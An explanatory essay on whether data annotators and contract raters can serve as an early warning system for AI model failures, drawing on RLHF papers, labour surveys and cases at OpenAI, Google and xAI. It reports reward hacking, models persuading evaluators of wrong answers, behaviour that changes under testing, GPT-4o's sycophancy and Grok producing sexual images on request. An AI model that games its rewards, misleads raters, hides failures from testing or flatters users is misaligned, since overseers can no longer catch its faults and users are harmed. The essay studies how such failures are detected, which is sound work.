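# Data annotators and contract raters as an early warning system for AI model failures

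## The proposal and the people it depends on

Data annotators are people AI companies pay, mostly through outside firms, to label data, rate model outputs, write example answers or test models by hand. The proposed early warning system would collect what they notice about a model beyond what they are assigned to judge, and pass it to someone at the company who can act on it.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an accident at OpenAI that is an early illustration of the idea. The researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive, happy tone. Labelers from the data firm Scale AI picked the happiest of four possible continuations of each passage. Their instructions told them to rate sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, even if its mood was cheerful. Then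 a code change introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward, so that training rewarded the text people liked least. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty that ties the model to ordinary language, so the model was trained to write natural prose that would get the lowest possible rating. It soon produced only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent.

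The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They wrote that something like Toyota's Andon cord, which a worker pulls to halt the assembly line, could have prevented this by letting any labeler stop the run.

Their account doesn't make clear whether any labeler saw the obscene text during the run. It is quite possible, since the team did some of its training "online", with labelers rating fresh samples from the model as it changed. Scale's interface showed a labeler one passage and four continuations and returned a number from 0 to 3. In that interface, even a conscientious labeler who saw four obscene continuations of a harmless paragraph could only pick the least bad one and go on to the next passage.

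The proposal is to give annotators a channel for reporting observations that their task doesn't ask for. The strongest version would let them halt a training run. A weaker version would let them message an engineer, but in 2019 that would have worked only if an engineer had been awake to read the message.

Other industries have run channels like this for decades, and two of their terms are useful here. Sentinel surveillance means collecting reports of defined events from a chosen, motivated group of observers instead of from everyone. Public health agencies use it when they prefer good reports from a few people to patchy reports from many. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, because of luck or because someone caught the problem in time. The 2019 run was a near miss, since as far as the paper records, only the training run was lost.

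### How ratings train a model

OpenAI's experiment was an early use of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on language models. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and an annotator chooses between them. The developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people will prefer. They then train the first model by trial and error to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original way of writing. Ziegler and colleagues needed only 5,000 human comparisons to change the model's style, and used up to 60,000 to teach it to summarise.

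The arithmetic has a consequence for early warning. Write $r(x,y_i)$ for the reward model's score of answer $y_i$ to prompt $x$, and $y_b$ for the answer the annotator picked. Training adjusts the scores to make this fraction as large as possible:

$$\frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_i e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

Adding the same constant to every score leaves the fraction unchanged, so a comparison shows which answer is better but not whether all of them are terrible. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that in current practice the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative, and every answer shown may be wrong. Some rating screens offer eight grades of preference between two answers, but reward model training typically uses only which answer won.

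Lambert also explains why annotators might see trouble early. Preference data works best when it comes from the current family of models, so developers send annotators the output of a version still in training. It is uncertain how much of this output people still read, because AI models now supply part of the ratings and the share of human and AI ratings used for the latest models is not public.

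### The work and the people who do it

Many annotators still do the classic task of comparing two answers. For professional work such as law or medicine, companies also pay experts to write rubrics. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) defines a rubric as a list of criteria for a good answer, with more weight on the important ones and negative criteria for frequent or serious errors. Each item has to make sense on its own so that a person or an automated judge can check it separately. The resulting score is used as the reward in training.

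Other annotators check reasoning or the work of agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Reboot's first-person account *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* describes how a mathematics annotator marks the line where the model's reasoning first fails, writes the correct step and lets the model try again from there, typically up to three or four times before the whole argument holds. Red-teamers look for a model's weaknesses by trying to make it misbehave. Some annotators grade what appear to be real users' conversations with a chatbot, so they are one of the few groups who see how a model behaves after release.

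Few of these people work for the company whose model's output they read. The AI company contracts with a vendor, which recruits, pays and supervises the annotators. The two agree on detailed instructions, and the vendor delivers the data in weekly batches. In Lambert's example, a smaller contract lasts six weeks and costs about $500,000. The vendor may also get workers from other firms. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, drew on a survey of 160 US data workers between April and July 2025. The workers named 28 vendors, including GlobalLogic, which supplies raters for Google products. GlobalLogic employs some raters directly and takes others from at least seven staffing firms. Two contracts separate a rater at one of those staffing firms from the engineers who train the model.

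*A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) shows how that distance affects communication. Researchers gave 7 annotators inside their company and 40 outside it the same kind of work, building dialogues for a model that looks up documents. The internal annotators could ask questions and get immediate, personal replies. Instructions and feedback for the external annotators went through an intermediary, which received the feedback in batches and could pass it on as it saw fit.

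There is no public count of this workforce. AWU-CWA and TechEquity put the number of people behind the main models at "likely tens of thousands". That looks low for 2026, because a single vendor, Mercor, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 per contractor per day. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the better-paid workers as a mix of professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people working extra hours on top of full-time jobs, and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

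Pay varies widely. On 5 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* listed 4,968 open roles with a median advertised rate of $50 an hour. The site's *The AI Training Rate Card* gave a median of $90 for red-teaming jobs open to US residents, ranging from $50 at Mercor to $150 at AfterQuery. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters have offered civil rights attorneys $400 an hour. The workers in the union survey reported a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year.

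Part of that gap exists because the survey went out over social media and worker networks and reached many search and chatbot raters, while the job boards lean towards experts. Another part exists because advertised rates can exceed what workers actually earn. The mathematician in Reboot's account signed up for $50 an hour, but half the tasks were reviews of other people's prompts at $25, and a prompt that the model answered correctly too quickly earned nothing.

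Survey respondents had been with their current employer for a median of one year. This matters for early warning because someone who arrived last month has little sense of how the model used to behave.

### Where an unasked-for observation can go

Suppose an annotator is comparing two answers for tone and notices that both describe a web search the model never ran. The instructions do not mention this problem. A normal rating platform has four places where the annotator could record it.

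Raters can first try reporting a failure in a comment box, if there is one. Anthropic's early rating screen, which Lambert reproduces, had a field for notes and a general rating of the conversation alongside the choice between answers. But the reward model is trained on the choice, and a note has no effect until a person reads it. Several workers told AWU-CWA and TechEquity they were frustrated at having no way to give nuanced feedback that might improve the tool. In *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), a study of how crowd workers learn about the risks of disturbing tasks, task designers complained that they had trouble getting workers to respond even to broad questions. Workers said they could be too tired or shaken after a task to write anything, and several wanted a reply when they did raise a problem.

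Skipping the task is easier, but it conveys almost no information. When AWU-CWA and TechEquity asked workers about time targets, more than 60% said they at least occasionally skip or escalate tasks because the target is too short, and a third said they do so frequently every week. A skip prompted by alarming output would go unnoticed among these. Google has also limited skipping. Its raters could once skip specialised Gemini answers that were beyond their expertise, but since late 2024 Google has encouraged them to rate the parts they understand.

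Annotators can still use team chat or go to a supervisor. Both are useful for getting an instruction explained, but they usually reach only the vendor, whose staff have a batch to deliver and may know no more about the model than the annotator does. Confidentiality agreements discourage the annotator from taking the matter elsewhere. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, mentions several AI teams that experimented with better communication between engineers and annotation teams. Their aim was mutual understanding and accountability, rather than a system for catching new failures.

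### Why a rating is not a flag

Ratings will sometimes reveal that a model has started to misbehave, because annotators will mark it down and the company will see the scores fall. But annotators who rate a model are answering questions that somebody at the AI company wrote in advance. A flag is an annotator's report that something is wrong with the model, whether or not anyone asked.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of ratings: those that extend the designers' own judgment, those that serve as evidence about facts, and those that carry their own authority. Ratings that serve as evidence are the closest to flags. The paper's example is a 2022 DeepMind project in which annotators checked a chatbot's replies against rules such as a ban on financial advice. But the designers had to think of each rule first. Rubrics have the same limit, because a model loses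 no points for a failure that matches none of the criteria.

The 2019 experiment also contains a less obvious case of this than the sign flip. Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarise articles and Reddit posts, and told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but did not tell them to penalise copying. The models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. On Reddit posts, labelers preferred the results to summaries written by people by 96% to 4%. The researchers think that many labelers were checking for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy, in which case those labelers had seen what the model was doing. Their ratings followed the instructions and reinforced the copying. The team would have learned more from a single comment that the summaries were pasted from the article than from another thousand comparisons.

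Annotators also can't protest through their ratings, because such judgments are noisy. Two labelers chose the same continuation as the happiest 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and even two of the researchers agreed only 62% of the time. To keep quality up, Scale mixed in test items on which trusted labelers had already agreed and removed freelancers who did badly on them. An annotator who gave odd answers in protest would have looked careless. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that it may be better to ask people to describe what is wrong with a summary than to rank it, because two people who disagree about the worst problem may still agree that each has found a real one.

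Annotators do have the instructions, which almost nobody outside the company has. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an earlier edition of the textbook, Lambert points out that outsiders have no good way to check whether a model's behaviour matches what its developers told annotators to reward. An annotator can routinely compare the model's answers with the guidelines while working.

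### The five links

An observation has to pass through five steps before it can change anything, and the night of the sign flip is a convenient test of each.

1. Exposure: an annotator has to see the failure. In 2019 this depended on whether that run was collecting fresh labels as it went.
2. Recognition: the annotator has to realise that it is a failure. This would have been easy, because the instructions singled out that very kind of text. Most new kinds of misbehaviour come with no such description.
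3. Reporting: the annotator has to tell someone, by some means other than the rating. The interface offered a number from 0 to 3.
4. Analysis: someone has to collect the reports, set aside the mistaken ones and notice when many people are describing the same thing. OpenAI's paper mentions nobody with that job.
5. Action: someone with authority over the model has to respond in time. Everyone who could have stopped the run was in bed.

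Losses compound along the chain. If each link worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, about 59% of failures would lead to action, compared with 3% if each worked half the time. This favors working on the weakest links first, since raising a link from 10% to 20% doubles the share of failures that lead to action, while raising one from 80% to 90% increases it by an eighth.

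## What annotators see and which failures they can recognise

Any reporting channel is limited to the failures that annotators see and recognise. An annotator's task determines which version of the model and which of its outputs they see, and how much information they have to check those outputs against.

### What reaches the screen

In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues collected every rating on text from the starting model, so labelers on these "offline" runs couldn't see how training changed it. Labelers on the online runs saw text from the current model, and a steady share of their tasks put two continuations from the starting model beside two from the current one. This layout is good for noticing that a model has changed, but the requests to Scale contained only the texts, so labelers couldn't know which were new. The team found the online system hard to run and planned to work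 in batches instead, collecting ratings, training on them, and then sampling the new model for the next round. With batches, labelers can't see a failure that develops during a round of training until the next batch.

Software also removed some outputs before anyone saw them. In the sentiment task, labelers saw only continuations with a full stop in roughly the right place, so they would not have known if the model had stopped finishing its sentences. The removed continuations got a fixed low score during training.

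In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection of human preference data, annotators compare answers from two different models, and in longer conversations they judge only the last answer. They justify each choice in a sentence or two, where they could mention anything that surprised them. Many annotators don't know whose model they are reading. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, a newsletter's summary of reporting on the industry, describes employers who assign work without naming the client, the application or the purpose. An annotator who doesn't know the model or its version can't tell whether a fault is new.

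Rubric work further narrows what annotators examine. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) instructs annotators to judge whether one fixed output meets one stated criterion and not to score its overall quality. An annotator checking whether a research report covers a particular topic has little reason to read the rest of it closely.

Annotators who check agents have the opposite problem, because there is more text than they can read. The failed runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of AI search agents, averaged 73 messages and 65,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The researchers therefore had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each run first and suggest where the error might be. Annotators started from these suggestions, which they could move or reject. For *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of human verdicts on AI judges, people reviewed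 only runs in which at least one judge had already marked an error.

Much less is publicly known about what red-teamers and reviewers of real conversations see. Red-teamers choose their own prompts, so they can reach failures that ordinary use would almost never produce, but they see few ordinary answers. Reviewers of real conversations see answers that the model wrote for a user rather than a grader, but they can't ask the user whether the advice worked.

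The way a company samples outputs can hide a failure from raters. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how alike language models' answers are, generated 50 answers to each query, grouped the similar ones, and gave human raters one answer from each group. This spared the raters from reading near-duplicates, but it also meant they saw very little of the similarity the paper was studying.

### The Gemini skip rule

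Companies also decide which raters see specialised answers. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported on internal Google guidance that limits when raters can skip Gemini prompts. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes the new rule: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters who don't know the field are told to add a note saying so. They may still skip a prompt if a large part of the material is missing, or if the content is harmful and requires a special consent form.

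One contractor objected that skipping had been a way to pass the task to someone better qualified. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* reported a concern that more wrong answers on subjects such as healthcare would reach the public. Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, in aggregate, help measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the change need not affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters score only what they understand. Google also pointed to a benchmark for factual accuracy it had released that week.

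Google's reply is reasonable as a defence of the ratings. For early warning, the new rule means that people see more specialised answers, but often they can't tell whether those answers are right. The notes could partly make up for this. If Google counted them by subject, it would know in which subjects raters had checked the formatting but nobody had checked the substance.

### The odds of catching a rare failure

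Suppose a failure appears in a share $p$ of a model's outputs, and a rater who sees it recognises it with probability $s$. Any one output then leads to recognition with probability $ps$. If the outputs are independent, all $n$ of them go by unrecognised with probability $(1-ps)^n$, so the chance that at least one leads to recognition is:

$$1-(1-ps)^n$$

In a hypothetical case, a failure appears once in 10,000 outputs, raters recognise it one time in five, and they rate 20,000 outputs. The product $ps$ is 1 in 50,000, and the formula gives about a 33% chance that anyone recognises the failure. A chatbot that gives 10 million answers a day would produce it about 1,000 times a day.

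The company would need to rate about 150,000 outputs to raise the chance to 95%. Raising $p$ by choosing the prompts costs much less. If questions on one subject produce the failure in 1 answer in 100, moving 1,000 of the 20,000 ratings to that subject raises the chance to about 91%. But someone has to suspect the subject first, so targeted prompts work best for variations on known failures.

Having several people rate each output for quality control can make a failure less likely to be recognised. *HelpSteer3-Preference* had three to five people rate every sample. With five raters per output instead of one, 20,000 ratings cover only 4,000 outputs, and the chance that someone recognises the failure drops from 33% to about 24%. Five people are more likely than one to recognise a failure when it comes up, but it comes up less often in the smaller set of outputs.

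The formula also treats every failure as equally recognisable. If raters instead always recognised one kind of failure in five and never recognised the other four, the average $s$ would still be 0.2, but the chance would fall to about 17%, and more ratings could never raise it above 20%. Real failures are probably closer to this case, because some kinds are obvious to almost everyone and others to almost no one.

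### Agreement, and what the labelers missed

How well raters recognise failures depends partly on whether they share an idea of what a bad answer is. In Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment task, labelers agreed with one another 38% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 62% of the time. On summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers agreed with one another 61% of the time and the labelers with one another 46%, but a labeler and a researcher agreed only 38% of the time (give or take five points). Still, the labelers seem to have shared a standard that the researchers didn't.

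The likely candidate is copying. Labelers preferred even the first three sentences of a Reddit post, copied unchanged, to a summary written by a person 97% of the time. Copying also made the trained model more truthful. When the researchers checked 30 of its Reddit summaries themselves, 26 were accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained on human-written examples. A labeler looking at one copied summary had little reason to object. The problem was that the model copied nearly every time. The researchers could have looked across thousands of summaries, but they wrote that they "failed to detect and penalize this behavior."

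Raters also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat their own comparisons three days later, with their earlier choices hidden. They made the same choice as before 68% of the time.

These figures mostly concern taste, and people agree more often on factual questions. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), pairs of graduate students in AI judged whether an agent controlling a computer had completed its task. They were given written criteria for success and the full record of each run, including screenshots, and they agreed on 89% to 99% of runs, depending on the agent. Low agreement on which of two answers is nicer is therefore weak evidence of whether a rater can spot a clear breach of the instructions.

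### Long agent transcripts

Annotators find it much harder to say where an agent went wrong. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 computer science students looked for the earliest decisive error in failed runs averaging 156 steps. In half the runs, that error came at least 48 steps before the end. Pairs of annotators chose the same step 40% of the time, and 38% of pairs chose steps more than 20 apart. The students knew in advance that every run had failed, whereas an annotator doing routine work would first have to notice the failure.

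The difference between these two results is encouraging for a warning channel, because annotators only need to flag that something is wrong with a run. An engineer with better tools can then look for the cause. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports higher agreement between annotators on where failures began and what caused them, but both annotators reviewed a draft written by an AI model. Those figures deserve less weight, because two people who start from the same draft are likely to agree more than two who start without one.

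The best measurement of something like $s$ comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 36 programmers each used a coding agent on six short Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants could see the requirements and knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). Beginners did so in 17% of cases and advanced programmers in 57%. In the earlier example, those two rates give detection chances of about 28% and 68%.

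The rate also varied by task, from 8% to 75%, which supports the suspicion that a single average for $s$ hides large differences. In 79% of the misses, participants rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A warning channel that relies on people to report when they feel unsure would have missed most of these defects.

Two further results suggest ways to raise $s$. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain some of the gain. Participants also caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, compared with 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that telling annotators what they missed and occasionally putting an obvious failure in the queue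 would keep them more alert.

A better display may not be enough to help people recognise an agent's errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each with an agent that uses a web browser. One participant believed the agent's log, which recorded three items added to a food order, when the basket contained only two. The researchers then built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

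Sometimes the transcript doesn't contain evidence of the failure, particularly with reward hacking, where an agent gets a high score by exploiting the way the task is scored instead of doing the work. *BenchShield* (2026) tested whether an AI judge could identify reward hacking in 40 runs, given the task, transcript and outcome of each. The judge was right 36% of the time and missed 65% of the real cases. The missing evidence was in places such as the scoring program's source code and the record of what reached that program. People might read the transcripts better than the judge did, but they would lack the same evidence.

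People do better when the run is short and they know what to look for. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), three software engineers reviewed artificially generated runs, averaging about 26 messages, for reward hacking. They agreed closely, at 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Reading time is the other limit. Annotators for *Counsel* took 20 to 30 minutes per run. In *TRAIL* (2025), a similar dataset, the first reading took 30 to 40 minutes per run, and four rounds of checking brought the total to about two hours. Reading 20,000 runs once, at half an hour each, would take 10,000 hours and cost $500,000 at an assumed $50 an hour. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises interviews with developers, which suggest that people with this much to read spot-check it.

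### Convincing wrong answers

Training on ratings could make failures harder to recognise. If raters mark down the errors they notice, training tends to remove those errors and leave the ones they miss. Wen and colleagues tested a similar idea in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using programming problems and questions about long stories. They reported that RLHF made models better at convincing human evaluators but no better at the tasks, so wrong answers became more persuasive.

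A later re-analysis, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, traced part of this to faults in the experiment. The code cut the stories so short that in about 87% of cases the model didn't have enough information to answer, and it also truncated roughly a third of the programming problems. The reward model wasn't given the stories, so it could reward arguments only for sounding good.

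The reviewers re-ran one of the story experiments with the full text, a newer model and a prompt that let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had slipped from about 52% to about 50%. When they shortened the text again but kept their other changes, the model did little better than guessing, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The older model or the prompt may therefore explain some of the original result. The reviewers didn't repeat the part with human evaluators or re-run the programming task, so it is still unclear how much ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people. They accept that the incentive exists and has caused trouble in products trained on users' reactions, as in the GPT-4o case in the next section.

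Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as realistic because human evaluators often have to judge with limited information. This argument does little to support the claim that ordinary RLHF misleads people, but it fairly describes many raters' work. A rater who has the story and time to read it can catch an invented quotation, while one who has only the answer is judging how it sounds. AI companies can change this by giving raters the source and enough time to use it.

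### Disagreement as information

When raters disagree, dataset builders usually take the majority view. *HelpSteer3-Preference* averages the three scores that agree most, so with five raters it discards the two outliers. An outlier is often a mistake, but it could also come from the only rater who noticed a problem.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to tell apart three reasons why annotators disagree about whether an answer is safe: someone misunderstood the task, the written policy is ambiguous, or people hold different values. The method uses each annotator's past ratings to fit a short set of rules, such as "unsafe if the user asks for advice and the model changes the subject." Comparing one annotator's rules with those fitted to experts' ratings shows where the annotator consistently differs from the experts.

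They applied it to 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people. Some annotators had misread the task and called a conversation unsafe because the user behaved badly, even when the model responded well. Clearer instructions would fix that. Others objected when the model changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked friendly follow-up questions about a harmful topic. The experts had marked these answers safe, but the policy didn't clearly cover them. These objections are close to being flags, since several people had independently noticed a pattern in the model's responses.

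The method has two limits as an early warning tool. It needs many ratings from each person, preferably on the same conversations, and few commercial projects pay 123 people to read the same ones. It also builds its rules from a prepared list of concepts, which won't include failures that nobody has thought of.

Oesterling and colleagues prefer to infer annotators' reasons because asking for them is expensive and people often misreport how they reached a decision. Ziegler and colleagues recommended asking people to describe what is wrong. The two views are compatible because an annotator may misreport their own reasoning and still be right that a paragraph cites a court case that doesn't exist, which anyone can check.

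### Failure types

Some failures can't be found in any single output. Suppose a model comparing two equally good products recommends the same one 55% of the time. No individual recommendation is wrong, and distinguishing 55% from an even split takes about 780 comparable answers (at the usual 5% false alarm rate and 80% chance of detection). A rater whose queue mixes recipes, code and travel plans will never see that many. Slow changes are also hard to notice because raters adjust to them. When Ziegler and colleagues asked for scores from 1 to 10, the scores drifted during training as labelers got used to the model's changing output.

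A model that behaves differently when it detects a test is even harder to catch. A rating task may well look like a test, so the failure could be common in real use without raters ever seeing it. In that case, $p$ in the formula would be zero, and more ratings wouldn't help. Reviewers of real conversations have a better chance of catching the failure, provided the misbehaviour shows in the text.

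The table sorts failures by how likely a rater is to notice them during ordinary rating work. The placement is a judgment based on the studies above, since none of them compared all these types directly.

| How noticeable | Failure | What the rater is up against | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to notice | Inappropriate tone | Little, if the rater reads the whole answer | A place to comment on it |
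| Easy to notice | Repetition within an answer | Little, though a rubric may not mention it | A place to comment on it |
| Easy to notice | Explicit or offensive content | Software may filter it out first | Sending raters a sample of filtered outputs |
| Noticeable only across many outputs | Drift between versions | Raters get used to gradual change and may not know the version | Old and new answers side by side, with dates |
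| Noticeable only across many outputs | Small biases | Each answer is acceptable alone | Hundreds of answers to similar prompts |
| Noticeable only across many outputs | Copying, or the same answer every time | Sampling may remove near-duplicates | Several answers to one prompt, unfiltered |
| Mostly invisible to a rater | Behaviour that changes under testing | The model may behave well on rating tasks | Review of real conversations |
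| Mostly invisible to a rater | Errors beyond the rater's knowledge | A wrong answer reads like a right one | Experts, source documents and time |
| Mostly invisible to a rater | Agent errors that leave no trace in the transcript | The evidence is in files and logs elsewhere | Access to those records |

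## Cases in which testers, raters or staff noticed a problem early

A few public cases show what has happened to warnings from people who work closely with a model. OpenAI's own staff, not contract raters, noticed the GPT-4o and goblin problems described below. Annotators play a larger part in the xAI and Google cases, but much less is public about what they reported and who read it.

### GPT-4o feels slightly off

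In April 2025, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, these changes seem to have made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, fed their anger and urged them to act impulsively. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of how the update got through its checks.

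OpenAI ran automated evaluations and safety tests, and gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model in what the company calls a "vibe check". The evaluations generally looked good and the users seemed to like the update, but some of the expert testers said the model felt slightly off.

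Accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. A New York Times investigation, reprinted in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describes more specific concerns. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the newspaper that the update was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of the same investigation, goes further, saying the team warned against release. The accounts could all be true if the team discussed sycophancy in chat but nobody entered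 it in the formal test results.

The doubts reached the people who decided on the launch. They considered whether to hold back the update because of subjective impressions, despite favourable measurements, and chose to launch it.

The measurements were weaker evidence than they looked. No pre-launch evaluation tracked sycophancy, so good scores did not show whether the model was sycophantic. The Decoder reports that this version won the A/B tests because users came back more often, as one would expect if the chatbot flattered them.

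OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. Late that night, staff tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision and promised to give such impressions more weight.

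The testers' report passed the first three of the five links and failed at the last two. It might have been harder to set aside if it had included examples, such as ten prompts on which the new version praised a bad idea and the old one didn't, rather than only a feeling. Engineers could then have run hundreds of similar prompts through both versions. They also had a written standard for judging the answers, because OpenAI's Model Spec, which publicly describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy.

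### The goblin count

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the check showed that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

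The goblin habit was hard to object to in any one answer and became noticeable only across many, like the copied summaries in OpenAI's 2019 experiment. The researcher had seen only a handful of cases, too few to show how common the habit was, but colleagues learned from them what to count, and the check was already under way.

OpenAI didn't find the first increase in mentions of goblins especially alarming at the time, and didn't find the cause for months. When GPT-5.4 came out, staff and users both noticed a bigger increase, which prompted a second analysis of where the mentions occurred. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" one accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins.

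The team then compared training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality was higher for outputs with the creature words. The habit had also spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI thinks reinforcement learning carried the style over, and that training on some of the model's own outputs then strengthened it.

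OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. Employees who tested it in Codex, the company's coding agent, immediately noticed that it mentioned goblins, and OpenAI had to add an instruction telling the model to avoid them.

The delay did little harm because the fault was trivial, but it shows how quickly a warning can stop being useful when a company trains one model while selling another. The November count could have helped GPT-5.5 only if someone had traced the cause before that model's training began. The same deadline would have applied to a warning about a more dangerous habit.

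Employees had some advantages over contract raters here. They used the models for their own work, knew which version they were using and could compare notes with colleagues. But contractors see some of the same material. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes leaked documents from a project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user wants, and rate and critique possible replies. Their guides cover sycophancy, so they can give sycophantic replies lower ratings.

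One guide also tells reviewers to escalate tasks "with potential safety concerns" or personal information. This lets them report problems outside the rating, but only of those two kinds. A reviewer who saw a third response mentioning goblins in one shift could note it in a critique, but would have no reason to think it was a safety concern.

### Grok and the undressing requests

Annotators at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also had a channel for reporting a defined kind of content. On 21 September 2025, Business Insider (2025) published an investigation into the training of Grok, the company's chatbot. According to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged for NSFW* (2025), the reporters interviewed more than 30 current and former workers, and twelve described seeing explicit material, including requests for AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Some said Grok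 had complied with such requests.

Those workers had orders to flag illegal content in an internal system. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot linked to sexually explicit requests* (2025) reports that this allowed xAI to quarantine the material and keep it out of future training data, and that the company later told workers to report it to their managers as well. Quarantining an image keeps the next model from learning from it, but doesn't make the current model less likely to produce another one unless someone also counts the flags and investigates why Grok produces such images. Whether anyone at xAI did so isn't public.

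The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects reports of child sexual abuse material, said xAI filed none for 2024, according to Tangermann's *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users*. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported AI-generated abuse material to the center. xAI's lack of reports is only weak evidence that it ignored its workers' flags, since the incidents they described may have happened in 2025. Tangermann also mentions a former worker who quit over the amount of upsetting material, so the company lost an experienced observer.

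In *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation from February 2026, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin quote a person who worked with Grok's image generator and, from the spring of 2025, often saw users ask it to "undress" people in photographs. This person estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. The following winter, Grok caused an international scandal by fulfilling such requests.

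The Post's reporters don't say whether the worker raised this with anyone. By then it might not have counted as a fault, because checking outputs against the guidelines doesn't help if the company has rewritten the guidelines to allow them. xAI had originally told people on several teams to skip sexual material so that Grok wouldn't learn to produce it, but by the summer of 2025 the same worker heard that labelling AI-generated nudes was fine.

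Safety teams at X, the social network where Grok answers users' posts, repeatedly warned management in meetings and messages that the AI tools could let people make sexual images of children or celebrities, possibly breaking the law. Two people described these warnings to Siddiqui and colleagues. Two also said the teams had trouble finding out which group at xAI to contact. For most of 2025, xAI's own AI safety team had only two or three members.

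In CNN's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*, Gold similarly cites a person with knowledge of X who said staff consistently raised concerns about inappropriate content, both internally and to Musk. Another source said Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" and had complained about restrictions on Grok's image generator at a meeting shortly before the scandal. Around the time of that meeting, three staff members who worked on safety and model behaviour announced that they were leaving.

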